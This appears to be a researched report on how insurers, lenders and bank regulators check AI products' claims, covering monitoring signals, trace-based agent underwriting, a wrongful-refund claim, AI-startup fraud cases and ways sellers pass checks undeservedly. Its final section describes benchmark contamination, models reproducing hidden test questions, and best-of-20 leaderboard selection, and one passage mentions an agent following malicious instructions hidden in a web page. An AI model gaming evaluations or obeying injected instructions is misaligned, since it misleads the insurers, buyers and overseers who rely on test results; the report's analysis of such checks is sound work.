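Exclusions could lead to better checks. Insurers with silent coverage have often asked nothing about AI, so excluding it often ends no existing inspection. Policyholders learn from the exclusion that they have a gap in coverage, and an insurer that sells a separate policy to fill it has a reason to test the product. Cyber insurance developed in roughly this order, with exclusions followed by a large market in dedicated policies. Some insurers already offer explicit AI coverage. CFC added it to seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters ask about AI governance as a condition of coverage, according to CSIS.

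CSIS is much more worried. It argues that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal", because an insurer that excludes every AI product doesn't need to know which ones are safe, so a careful seller can't earn a discount or regain coverage by improving its chatbot. It adds that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That seems overstated for AI, since companies already build products on models whose suppliers accept almost no liability for wrong answers.

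The history of cyber insurance supports part of each view. CSIS says that cyber underwriters' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice. But it also accepts Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's findings that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right, a market in AI insurance could replace silent coverage without producing many serious checks.

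The ISO exclusions are optional, so an insurer could leave them off the policy of a seller whose product passes a good test. The seller would then have a reason to improve the product, provided the coverage was worth more than the price of the test. In a Geneva Association survey, more than two-thirds of corporate insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI coverage. An extra 10% on a $20,000 premium is $2,000, while Armilla's assessment cost at least $10,000 in its 2024 sample terms. At those prices, an insurer could afford such an assessment only for larger policies, for buyers willing to pay much more than 10% extra, or for products where one assessment serves several customers.

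## Checking after the policy starts

After an insurer tests the retailer's refund chatbot, the supplier may update the model or the seller may rewrite the instructions. Quarterly retests like AIUC's could miss such a change for up to three months. The insurer could notice it sooner by reading the chatbot's activity logs.

### What an insurer can observe

Trout and colleagues list records that would help, and say that model suppliers and cloud companies already hold much of this information. The table covers five kinds of record and assumes that the chatbot's seller is the policyholder.

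| Signal | Who holds the data | Claim it tests | Could the seller alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model supplier, perhaps with a copy in the seller's logs | The chatbot runs on the model the insurer tested | Not in the supplier's records, but the seller can rewrite its instructions without changing the version |
| Volume of use | The supplier, which bills for it | The chatbot has about as many conversations as the premium assumes | Only by sending some conversations to another supplier |
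| Tool calls, such as refunds | The seller, and the retailer through its payment software | The chatbot takes only approved actions and stays within its limits | It could edit its own logs, but not the retailer's payment records |
| Blocked requests | The supplier for its own filter, the seller for any other | The filters are on | It could edit the log of its own filter only |
| Human overrides | The seller or the retailer | A person reviews risky refunds | Easily, since its staff can approve refunds without reading them |

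These signals can help an insurer tell whether its last test still applies, but they don't show whether an answer was right. The chatbot could run on the insured model with every filter on and still keep misstating the returns policy. An insurer that guarantees accuracy therefore still needs someone to grade a sample of conversations.

Volume of use is the easiest signal to turn into a price. The liability premium worked out earlier was $31,680 for 600,000 conversations, or about 5.3 cents each. If conversations double, expected claims double too, and a fixed premium brings in only half of what the insurer needs. Trout and colleagues compare usage data with the driving data that commercial vehicle insurers collect. They expect pricing by use to make coverage affordable for light users, who would no longer subsidize heavy ones.

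Counts of blocked requests are harder to interpret. If the supplier's filter normally stops 300 requests a month and the count falls to zero, someone has probably switched it off. If the count rises to 900, attackers may have found the chatbot, or the supplier may have made the filter stricter. To find out which, the insurer might have to read shoppers' private messages. Suppliers could also report anonymized totals of conversations by topic. A shift from customer support to financial advice would mean the seller had started using the chatbot for something the insurer never priced.

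Most checks after a policy starts are still only proposals. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to rely on frequent audits first and to get data from model suppliers later. The chatbot's insurer has no contract with the supplier, so it would presumably need the seller's consent and the supplier's cooperation to get that data.

Cyber insurers already monitor their policyholders, for example by scanning their systems for weaknesses, and Trout and colleagues argue that this reduces losses. Among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in US data, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios (claims paid as a share of premiums) had ratios more than 20% below the market's, but sorting insurers by their results would produce a gap even if they were all equally good. If the loss ratios of 20 identical insurers varied by luck around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the lowest five would average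 about 26%. A survey of German businesses is somewhat better evidence. Cyber losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, although the companies that bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

### Pricing an agent by what it did

An insurer with a full record of an agent's actions could use it to set the price. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* calls this "trace-economic underwriting", where a trace is the log of what the agent did on one task. The method first rates each action by how hard it is to undo. Reading a file gets 0, a completed payment 0.90 and a permanent deletion 1.00. It then multiplies that rating by a weighted total of four others: how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent was, when it acted and how clearly the logs tie any harm to the agent. An action that changes nothing therefore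 scores zero. A formula converts the scores into a chance of failure, which the insurer combines with what the customer could lose and the terms of the policy.

In the paper's worked example, a coding agent fixes the way a program reads dates and then updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions change nothing. The ninth overwrites the live records without a trial run, which raises the estimated chance of a loss from 5.9% to 22.6%. The tenth, a harmless check, lowers the estimate to 22.1% because it brings down the average score. An agent that added harmless searches would therefore look slightly safer. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the premium is $12,324 because it includes a charge for extreme losses. Few customers would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one task, so the score is more useful for stopping the agent before the ninth action than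 for setting a premium.

The paper compares setting prices by product, by type of customer and task, by the trace alone, and by the trace and customer together. The last method produced the $569 average error in the simulation described earlier. Better prices did not reduce the losses themselves, so the researchers also compared rules for interrupting an agent. They applied these rules to 1,000 real records of AI agents' work, mostly coding. The first loss figure in the table is based on the 72% reduction that the paper reports for its own rule.

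| When to interrupt the agent | Share of tasks interrupted | Average loss in the worst 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Before any deletion, database change or financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| When the expected saving exceeds the cost of interrupting | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| When a panel of AI reviewers recommends it | 51.3% | About $3,100 |

The researchers used records of real actions but estimated the losses. They matched each record to a type of customer and calculated what a failure would have cost, using 31 public cases as a guide to the amounts. Nobody interrupted the agents, so the estimated reduction in losses depends on an assumption about how much loss an interruption prevents. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but was reviewing suggested labels rather than starting from scratch. In the reviewed file, the explanation of the loss is marked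 fully right in only 53.7% of cases and partly right in the rest.

Failure was also much harder to predict from real records than from simulated ones. In the simulation, the estimated chance of failure had a rank correlation of 0.948 with the true chance, where 1 is perfect. On 5,000 real coding records, given one failed task and one successful task, the score would identify the failure about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same kind of data reached only 68%. An agent's actions therefore contain some information about its risk, but an insurer shouldn't expect prices based on real records to be nearly as accurate as the simulated ones. A failed coding task also isn't necessarily an insured loss.

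The formula would need new settings for the retailer's chatbot, because customer service agents sometimes fail by doing too little. Accurate prices may not be enough to keep an insurer in business. Even with a heavy charge for extreme losses, the simulated insurer's premiums covered its claims and expenses only 79.8% of the time, and fewer customers bought the insurance.

### Harbor's monitoring and insurance

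Harbor, a San Francisco startup that announced $10 million in seed funding on October 13, 2026, wants to sell monitoring and insurance together. By Harbor's own account in Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), its software finds all the AI agents a customer runs and measures the risk of each. It checks every decision against the customer's rules and blocks any that break them. It measures an agent again whenever the agent's model, tools or data change, which should catch an update much sooner than a quarterly retest.

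The monitoring appears to be in use, since Harbor says it works with regulated businesses, including banks and insurers, in the United States, Europe and Latin America. The insurance is harder to assess. Insurance Journal says Harbor already provides it, and Bipsiq's *Harbor Raises $10 Million in Seed Funding* (2026) says it covers operational losses and third-party claims. But Bipsiq also says the new money will pay for further development of the insurance, and Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) says Harbor "wants" to put its own money behind the remaining risk. Neither Insurance Journal nor Bipsiq names an insurer behind the policies, a limit or a claim. A customer should ask who would pay, because two $5 million lawsuits would use up all of Harbor's seed funding.

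Harbor argues that paying for losses gives an insurer a strong incentive to measure risk rigorously. As with AIUC, the strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss Harbor bears. A policyholder would also find it harder to edit records that Harbor keeps, but those records could decide whether Harbor has to pay. If Harbor's software failed to block a wrongful refund, Harbor would hold the evidence of its own mistake, so the policyholder should keep a copy of the logs.

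The blocking also depends on the rules and the data they use. A rule against refunds more than 14 days after delivery won't stop a late refund if the software has the wrong delivery date.

### Investigating a claim for wrongful refunds

Suppose the model supplier updates a retailer's chatbot on June 3. Over the next ten days, the chatbot issues 1,200 refunds that the retailer's policy doesn't allow, averaging $90 each. The retailer demands $108,000 from the company that sold it the chatbot, and the seller files an insurance claim. In its insurance application, the seller had named the model version and stated that a person approves every refund above $200.

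The investigator first has to establish what happened. The payment records give the date and amount of each refund, and the order records show which shoppers were entitled to one. The chatbot's logs link each payment to a conversation and show what the chatbot looked up before it paid. Suppose the logs also show that, before the update, the chatbot was already issuing 20 wrongful refunds a day. About 200 of the 1,200 wrongful refunds would probably have happened without the update, so the update accounts for roughly $90,000 of the loss.

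To find out whether the insured version was running, the investigator needs the supplier's record of which model answered each request. The seller's code may not show this, because it may request the latest version and look the same before and after the update. The investigator also needs the seller's change history. If the seller rewrote the chatbot's instructions on June 2, before the supplier changed the model, the chatbot was already different from the one the insurer had tested.

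The approval log and the history of the payment software's settings show whether the stated safeguard was on. Suppose 40 of the wrongful refunds were above $200, for a total of $16,000, and the log contains no approvals for them. If someone switched off the approval step before the seller applied for insurance, the seller's statement was false and the insurer may try to rescind the policy. If someone switched it off later, the statement was true when made, and the insurer would need a policy condition requiring the step to stay on. If the log contains 40 approvals, each within two seconds of the request, nobody was reviewing the refunds. The missing review explains only $16,000 of the loss, because the other refunds were too small to need approval.

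The cause may also matter, because some policies exclude failures of the supplier's model. Trout and colleagues suggest sending the same messages to the model without the seller's instructions, then checking those instructions and the documents the chatbot retrieved. An old returns page in the chatbot's files could produce the same refunds as a faulty update. Some evidence may have disappeared. For example, if an agent followed malicious instructions hidden in a web page, the page may have changed since.

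Without good logs, the insurer has to rely mostly on the seller's account. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that few claims will be large enough to justify the most detailed checks. An insurer wouldn't spend $40,000 on experts to dispute the $16,000 of unapproved refunds, so a seller with a small claim may never have to prove what it said about its product.

If the retailer claimed on its own cyber policy instead, it might have trouble showing that the policy applies. Most cyber policies are designed to cover security events, such as break-ins, but this chatbot used access that the retailer had deliberately given it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that some insurers may not treat it as a cyber event when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision. The chief executive of Armilla, which sells an alternative, told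 the reporters that cases with no conventional attacker are harder.

### AI claims on the public record

AI losses and lawsuits get much more publicity than the insurance claims that may follow them. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their insured clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. The figure doesn't show how many of those clients filed claims or were paid. The cases Rosanes describes (the fraud against Arup, the suit against Google and Air Canada's invented refund policy) are losses or lawsuits rather than recorded insurance claims.

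The Arup case shows how a dispute might begin. A claim for a loss like this could involve crime, cyber and social engineering coverage, and the insurer and the policyholder would probably argue over whether an employee fooled by a deepfake had made the transfer voluntarily.

The Munich Re underwriter's example of small losses on a fraud detection model during the pandemic is closer to a performance claim. His account suggests that the company has paid for some AI errors. But insurers generally keep individual claims private, so it is hard to estimate how many they have paid or refused.

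### Why a claim comes too late

Insurers often don't properly test what a seller told them until the seller files a claim. For many policies, checking every answer before the sale would cost more than the premium. After a claim, the insurer has much more money at stake, and the policy normally requires the seller to cooperate. Travelers investigated a ransomware claim from International Control Services and only then discovered that the company had misdescribed its security.

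Few sellers file an insurance claim in any one year, though. Suppose 1,000 sellers state that a person approves large refunds, and the statement is false for 200 of them. If 3% of those 200 file a claim during the year, the insurer can discover at most six of the false statements by investigating claims.

This is especially inadequate for rare, severe failures. Suppose a seller falsely says that its chatbot has a safeguard against dangerous allergy advice, and the chatbot has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a $20 million claim. There is a 95% chance that ten years will pass without such a claim, and during that time the seller's claims record will look the same as an honest seller's. The insurer would investigate only after a claim, when someone has already been hurt.

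Other insurers may not learn much from the case either. Trout and colleagues say that claims data can take a year or more to influence underwriting. They also warn that companies facing lawsuits may hide an investigation's findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

Monitoring can give a much earlier warning. Suppose the retailer's chatbot normally issues 200 refunds a day, and the June update raises that to 300. If the daily count varies only by chance, its standard deviation is about 14, so an increase of 100 would stand out on the first day. Pausing the chatbot that evening would have prevented about $81,000 of the loss. An insurer can also find a problem before it costs anything by tracking how often staff override the chatbot. If staff reject 30 of the 1,000 large refunds it proposes, it is getting about 3% of its most expensive decisions wrong.

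Dangerous allergy advice wouldn't show up in either count. When the chatbot wrongly tells a shopper that a cake is safe, it issues no refund and asks nobody for approval, so the insurer would learn of the mistake only if someone read the conversation and knew what was in the cake.

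## How lenders check AI companies

The bank that lent $3 million to the chatbot's seller gets repaid as long as the seller's twenty retailers keep paying. Lenders therefore check performance claims mainly through the borrower's accounts. Checking the accounts can reveal a bad product, but usually only after customers start to leave, and it may not work if the borrower has invented the customers. A bank that uses an AI model to decide whom to lend to has much more reason to test the model than a bank that lends to an AI company.

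### Before the loan

In *Lenders Beware* (National Law Review, 2026), the US law firm Goulston & Storrs advises lenders to find out how AI drives a borrower's revenue, how the borrower trains and maintains its models, and how much the business depends on other companies' data, infrastructure or tools. The chatbot's seller would answer that all its revenue comes from one agent, which runs on a rented model. The bank would learn that a price rise or a bad update by one supplier could hurt every retailer at once, but not whether the agent automates 70% of inquiries or 30%.

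The cheapest way to find that out is probably to call the retailers. Suppose ten of the twenty are unhappy and plan to leave. If the bank picks five at random, it has only a 1.6% chance of missing all ten. It would learn almost nothing from calling five chosen by the seller, who could pick only satisfied retailers.

### What the borrower promises

Goulston & Storrs suggests that the loan agreement have the borrower represent that it has the right to use customer data to train its AI, that it obtained its data legally, that it knows of no misuse of its models, and that its AI doesn't infringe anyone's intellectual property. It also suggests covenants to maintain reasonable AI governance and controls. Most of these promises are about legal rights and management. The closest to a performance claim is a suggested duty to report "material model failures".

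The firm doesn't expect such clauses to become standard soon, and at least one AI company borrowed without them. iLearningEngines (2024), which sold AI for workplace training and automation, filed its agreement with East West Bank for a credit line of up to $40 million. None of the agreement's representations or covenants sets a standard for how well the software must work.

| Type of clause | What iLearningEngines agreed to | What the clause concerns |
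|---|---|---|
| Representation | Its financial statements are fair and follow accounting rules | Revenue and cash |
| Representation | It owns its intellectual property and, as far as it knows, infringes nobody else's | Intellectual property |
| Covenant | Keep at least $8 million in cash with the bank | Cash |
| Covenant | Keep cash flow at 1.35 times its loan payments or more | Cash |
| Covenant | Earn at least 80% of planned revenue in each quarter of 2024 | Revenue |
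| Covenant | Keep debt below 4.5 times earnings, falling to 3 times | Debt and earnings |
| Reporting | Send a monthly report on recurring revenue and churn (customers leaving) | Revenue, and indirectly whether customers like the product |
| Inspection | Open its books once a year and let the bank verify what customers owe | Revenue |

One agreement can't show what most lenders do, and this one is two years older than Goulston & Storrs's advice. Its only promises about product quality required the borrower to keep its inventory free of material defects, and a company that sells access to software has little or no inventory.

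A few clauses could still have led the bank to examine the product. The bank could request any other business data it reasonably wanted, which might include automation rates. The borrower also had to carry the liability insurance customary for similar businesses. But as AI exclusions become more common, a customary policy may not cover the AI, so a bank that wants AI coverage has to read the exclusions.

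Under the agreement, forecasts made in good faith "are not to be viewed as facts", so an honest forecast that turns out wrong isn't a false representation. The 80% revenue covenant protected the bank instead.

### How a bad chatbot breaks a covenant

A product failure can make a borrower breach the cash-flow covenant. The chatbot's seller has $4.8 million in revenue and $3 million in running costs, which leaves $1.8 million to cover $900,000 of loan payments, a ratio of 2.0. If three retailers leave because the chatbot automates too little, revenue falls to $4.08 million and the ratio to 1.2, below the covenant's minimum of 1.35.

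The breach may come late, because East West Bank's version of the test uses the last four quarters. If the three retailers leave on January 1, the ratio is 1.8 at the end of March, 1.6 in June and 1.4 in September, and doesn't fall below the minimum until December. The monthly churn report would show the departures by the end of February, but the retailers may have been unhappy for most of a year before their contracts ran out.

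A lender that wants an earlier warning could define a "material model failure" with a number. For example, the seller might have to tell the bank within ten days if an outside reviewer's monthly sample falls below the threshold in the earlier insurance example, 465 correct answers out of 500. Even a chatbot that is 95% accurate would fall below that threshold by chance at least once in about one year out of five. A performance number is therefore better suited to a reporting duty, where a false alarm leads only to a phone call, than to a covenant whose breach is a default and lets the bank demand its money back.

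Default gives a lender a lot of power, and a lender that controls the borrower's accounts can act long before a court hears the case. If iLearningEngines missed a financial covenant, it had no grace period to fix the problem, and the bank could add two percentage points to the interest rate. The lenders could also demand immediate repayment, according to a note attached to the company's *Form 8-K* (2024). The company had to keep nearly all its cash at East West Bank, and the bank could take sole control of accounts after certain events.

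### Builder.ai's missing sales

Builder.ai, a London startup, sold a service for creating apps with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha. Its backers included Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and investors valued it at about $1.5 billion. In 2024, a group of lenders led by the Israeli firm Viola Credit lent it $50 million. The company had told the lenders it expected $220 million in sales for the year, but actual sales were about $50 million, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025).

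The sales figure fell in stages. In a longer version of the Bloomberg story, *Startup Builder.ai overestimated sales by 300% to key creditors*, Sun reports that the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, asked for more money in December, after the loan. The request alerted the board, which investigated and found that revenue was on course for about $100 million. By February the board had pushed Duggal out, authorized a $75 million injection and appointed Manpreet Ratia as chief executive. An independent auditor then put the year's revenue at about $50 million.

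At that point the lenders seized about $37 million from the company's accounts, roughly three-quarters of what they had lent. Ratia said that this left $5 million and that the company was filing for bankruptcy, but gave no clear reason for the seizure, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (May 20, 2025). In a note to investors, Ratia blamed the lenders for cutting off the company's funds and claimed that its recovery had been on track, according to *Builder.ai faced US probe before company collapsed, reports say* (Nicol-Schwarz, 2025).

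Bloomberg's sources called the sales discrepancy one factor in the seizure, so the lenders may have had other reasons. But published reports of the dispute are about sales and cash, and don't mention the lenders testing Natasha or complaining about the apps. US prosecutors also started with the company's accounts. They asked for accounting policies and a customer list, according to Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025), and later sought the former finance chief's communications with the auditor, according to Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025). Duggal and the company had denied misreporting, according to NeuronFeed.

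The $220 million forecast may have looked reasonable because the previous year's figure was also wrong. The Financial Times reported that Builder.ai expected to restate its 2023 sales from $180 million to about $45 million. The forecast implied growth of 22% from the original figure, which is modest for an AI startup, but nearly fivefold growth from the restated one. A lender that had compared the 2023 sales with the cash customers paid might have noticed the problem, since Nicol-Schwarz reports that some booked sales had gone uncollected for long periods.

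Reporters haven't identified the clause the lenders used. Under a covenant like East West Bank's, Builder.ai would have needed at least $176 million in sales over the year (80% of $220 million). Even sales at the board's first revised estimate would have clearly breached that covenant.

### Did 700 engineers pose as Builder.ai's AI?

Many news outlets reported that Builder.ai had used 700 engineers in India to pose as its AI. Outlook Business quotes Bernhard Engelbrecht, the founder of a finance company, whose post on X was the source of the claim. The claim seems to be false. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter that had repeated it, published a correction, *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, based on interviews with former Builder.ai engineers.

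According to the newsletter, about 15 engineers built Natasha's code generator, which used GPT and Claude models to plan and write code. Separately, outsourcing companies supplied between 500 and 1,000 developers in several countries, who worked on apps for customers. Builder.ai sold this work as a service, and the number 700 probably referred to these developers. The former engineers have reputations to protect, but their account is detailed and explains what both groups were doing.

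It doesn't settle how much of a typical customer's app the AI wrote. A lender would want to know, because people cost much more than software. Suppose 700 developers cost $25,000 a year each, or $17.5 million in total. That would be 8% of $220 million in sales, but 35% of $50 million. So the inflated sales figure would have made the business look much more automated than it was, even if nobody had said anything false about Natasha.

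### iLearningEngines' alleged fake customers

On June 28, 2024, ten weeks after iLearningEngines signed its credit agreement with East West Bank, the lenders raised its credit line from $40 million to $60 million. Valley National Bank provided the extra $20 million, and the company drew all of it the same day. The lenders also raised the minimum cash balance in the covenants from $8 million to $12 million.

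Hindenburg Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), later alleged that the company had largely fabricated its revenue. iLearningEngines filed for bankruptcy in December 2024, according to ElevenFlo, and a judge converted the case to a liquidation in March 2025. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged the company's former chief executive and former finance chief with defrauding investors and lenders by inventing "virtually all" of its customer relationships and revenue (Carrier Management, 2026).

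The company had reported $421 million in revenue for 2023, more than 1,000 business customers and about 4.4 million users. Prosecutors allege that at least 90% of the revenue was fake, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026). The charges are unproven. The $60 million credit line equaled about seven weeks of reported revenue, but if the charges are true, it exceeded the company's real revenue for the year, which was at most about $42 million.

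Most of the lenders' protections relied on records that the borrower could falsify. Fake sales make it easier to meet a revenue covenant, and fake customers lower the reported churn rate because they never cancel. The bank had also required the company to keep $25 million on deposit until it delivered a clean audit for 2023, but the executives allegedly deceived the auditors too.

Calling customers might not have helped either. According to Information Age, some of the alleged fake contracts were with companies that the executives or other employees controlled, so an accomplice could have confirmed the debt. Tracing sales to bank deposits wouldn't have been enough. New India Abroad reports that the indictment describes more than $144 million in circular transactions. In a circular transaction, a company sends money to a supposed customer, which sends it back as payment, so there is a real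 deposit for a fake sale.

The lenders' collateral was vulnerable to the same fraud, because a bank can't collect money from a customer that doesn't exist. According to Bondoro, the company's unaudited accounts for September 2024 showed about $149 million in assets, mostly money that customers supposedly owed.

Evidence of use would have been harder to fake. Suppose 4.4 million users each make ten requests a month, and each request costs the company half a cent in computing. The company's computing bill should be about $220,000 a month. If the computing supplier's records show $5,000, most of the users are probably inactive or don't exist. Even a lender that cares only about revenue therefore has good reason to check how much customers use the product. Testing the software's accuracy would have been less useful, because a program can work well without having any customers.

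### Nate and the hidden automation rate

In April 2025, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud over claims about the product itself. The app was supposed to let people buy from any online store with one tap while AI completed the checkout. According to the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger told investors that the AI needed human help only in "edge cases", while the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines allegedly completed the purchases by hand. These are allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent.

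The alleged victims were equity investors, who put in more than $40 million. An equity investor profits if the company grows quickly, and Nate could grow much more cheaply if software did the work. A lender gets back only its loan plus interest, which a profitable call center marketed as AI might have been able to pay.

Nate's investors asked about automation during due diligence and allegedly got false answers, although the company had a dashboard that displayed the true rate. Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret, according to the indictment. An investor or lender could ask to see such a dashboard under a confidentiality agreement and treat a refusal as a reason not to invest or lend. It would still need to check the dashboard against order logs, since a founder who lies about the rate could also alter the display. Public reporting can also help. The Information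 reported in 2022 that Nate was using human labor, according to Fortune (2025), but the investors may already have paid by then.

Hidden labor also costs money, so a lender can look for it in the accounts. Suppose a bank suspects that people are secretly answering the refund chatbot's messages. The twenty retailers have a combined 12 million conversations a year with customers. At five minutes each, answering them all would take 1 million hours and cost $5 million at $5 an hour. The seller's running costs are only $3 million, so people can't be handling all the conversations.

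But suppose the AI automates 30% of inquiries and hidden workers handle another 40%, which lets the seller advertise 70% automation. The workers would need 400,000 hours and cost $2 million, which would fit within the seller's running costs. To rule this out, the bank would need to see whom the seller pays and for what.

### When a bank tests the model itself

A bank has much more at stake when it buys an AI model than when it lends to the company that makes it. The bank can lose $3 million on a $3 million loan to the vendor, but if it uses the vendor's model to make $200 million of loans, every additional 1% that borrowers don't repay costs it $2 million. Insurance on the model may cover some of that loss, but the bank still has to decide whether to trust the model's predictions.

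*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes how a US bank might do this. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued it on April 17, 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, such as a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. It divides validation, the process of checking that a model works as expected, into three parts.

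| Part of validation | What the bank examines | What it might ask about a credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | The design, assumptions, choice of data and developer's tests | Did the vendor train it on borrowers like ours? |
| Outcomes analysis | How predictions compare with what happened | Did about 4% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 4% default? |
| Ongoing monitoring | Whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change | Have its predictions become worse since interest rates rose? |

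Validation generally comes before the bank first uses a model. If the bank needs the model urgently, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until validation is done. They also recommend "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough authority to force changes. This independent review addresses a weakness in many checks on AI sellers, which rely on test results supplied by the seller.

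A vendor may refuse to show the bank its code, data or methods. The agencies acknowledge this but still recommend that the bank, or an outside firm it hires, learn how the vendor designed the model, what data it used and how well the model performs. The bank should then keep comparing the model's predictions with outcomes. If the vendor customizes the model for the bank, the bank should document and evaluate the changes.

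A lender can compare a model's predictions with loan outcomes without seeing the vendor's code. Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past loans, of which 400 (4%) defaulted. It runs the original applications through the vendor's model and looks at the 1,000 that the model rates as riskiest. A random 1,000 would include about 40 defaults. If the model's 1,000 include 180, the model is clearly better than chance at identifying risky borrowers. Rejecting all 1,000 would have cut the default rate on the remaining loans to 2.4%, but also turned away 820 people who repaid.

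The result could mislead the bank if the vendor had trained the model on the same loans, because the model might have learned which borrowers defaulted. The agencies mention out-of-time testing, which avoids this by using loans from a later period than the training data. The bank may then have to wait a year or more for enough loans to default.

Past loans are also poor evidence for another common claim, that a model lets a bank approve more people without more defaults. The bank has no repayment records for applicants it rejected. To test the claim, it could lend small amounts to some applicants its old method would have rejected and see whether they repay. That costs money if the vendor is wrong, but much less than switching every loan to the new model at once.

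Banks don't have to follow the guidance. The agencies state that ignoring it won't lead to supervisory criticism, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but smaller banks may also find it relevant if they rely heavily on complex models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they didn't need to validate models every year. A small bank is less likely than a large one to have staff who can challenge a vendor's tests, so it may depend more on the vendor's claims.

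The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. If a bank used a version of the refund chatbot to answer its own customers, it would have to rely on its general risk management to decide what to test. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to request information soon about how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents.

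## How a seller can pass the check without deserving to

A bank that tests a vendor's credit model on old loans can get a misleadingly good result if the vendor trained the model on the same loans. An insurer that tests the retailer's refund chatbot has the same problem, and a mediocre chatbot can also pass in several other ways. Few of them require the seller to state anything false, and most can happen by accident.

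### Training on the test

Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of real conversations right. An insurer tests it with 1,000 questions, but the seller saw 500 of them in an earlier audit and taught the chatbot the answers. The chatbot gets all 500 of those right and 450 of the other 500, so it scores 95%.

Researchers call this contamination, and it was one of Gallagher Re's objections to public benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four models by giving each a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then letting it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the answers, and copied a typo. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while a DeepSeek model reproduced 9%.

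The researchers then marked every reproduced question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. The DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the problems without having seen them.

ERNIE is a base model, the raw version that a developer later trains into an assistant, but the researchers also found signs of the same problem in finished agents. When they asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a music task, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden test. It also solved 83.8% of a set of 89 coding tasks, but only 68.0% of altered versions of them. That drop is weaker evidence, because the altered tasks may be harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026) found in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language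 Model Leaderboards* that rewording one benchmark cut accuracy by about 21 points even for uncontaminated models.

Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 older public models on original and reworded questions, and the two rankings were almost identical. They concluded that contamination mostly raises every model's score together. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but a performance guarantee pays out when accuracy falls below a fixed number. If every chatbot's score is 2 points too high, the ranking is still correct, but the insurer charges too little for every guarantee. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, estimated that contamination added 3 to 5 points, depending on the subject, to scores on a widely used knowledge test.

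Rewording the questions is a cheap countermeasure, but a seller can train on reworded questions too. Xiao and Cheng found that when models had learned the reworded versions, comparing their original and reworded scores didn't reveal the cheating, but testing them on newly written questions did. An insurer can get new questions from last week's real conversations, provided the seller hasn't changed the chatbot since. Grading 500 answers at two minutes each takes about 17 hours, which costs $1,000 at $60 an hour. The insurer has to pay this again at each renewal, because questions the seller has seen are no longer secret.

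### The best of 20 scores

The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

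To test how much luck affects scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, but a company that submitted both copies could publish only the higher score. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 versions added about 50 points. Elsewhere the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize, though that competition doesn't explain why identical copies got different scores.

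The chatbot's seller could benefit from luck in the same way. Suppose it has 20 versions, all exactly 93% accurate, and tests each on its own random sample of 500 conversations. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 500), or 1.14 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score averages about 93 + 1.87 × 1.14, or roughly 95%. Any one version has about a 4% chance of scoring 95% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 59%. In the earlier pricing example, an insurer that believed the 95% would charge $2,400 for coverage worth $54,600.

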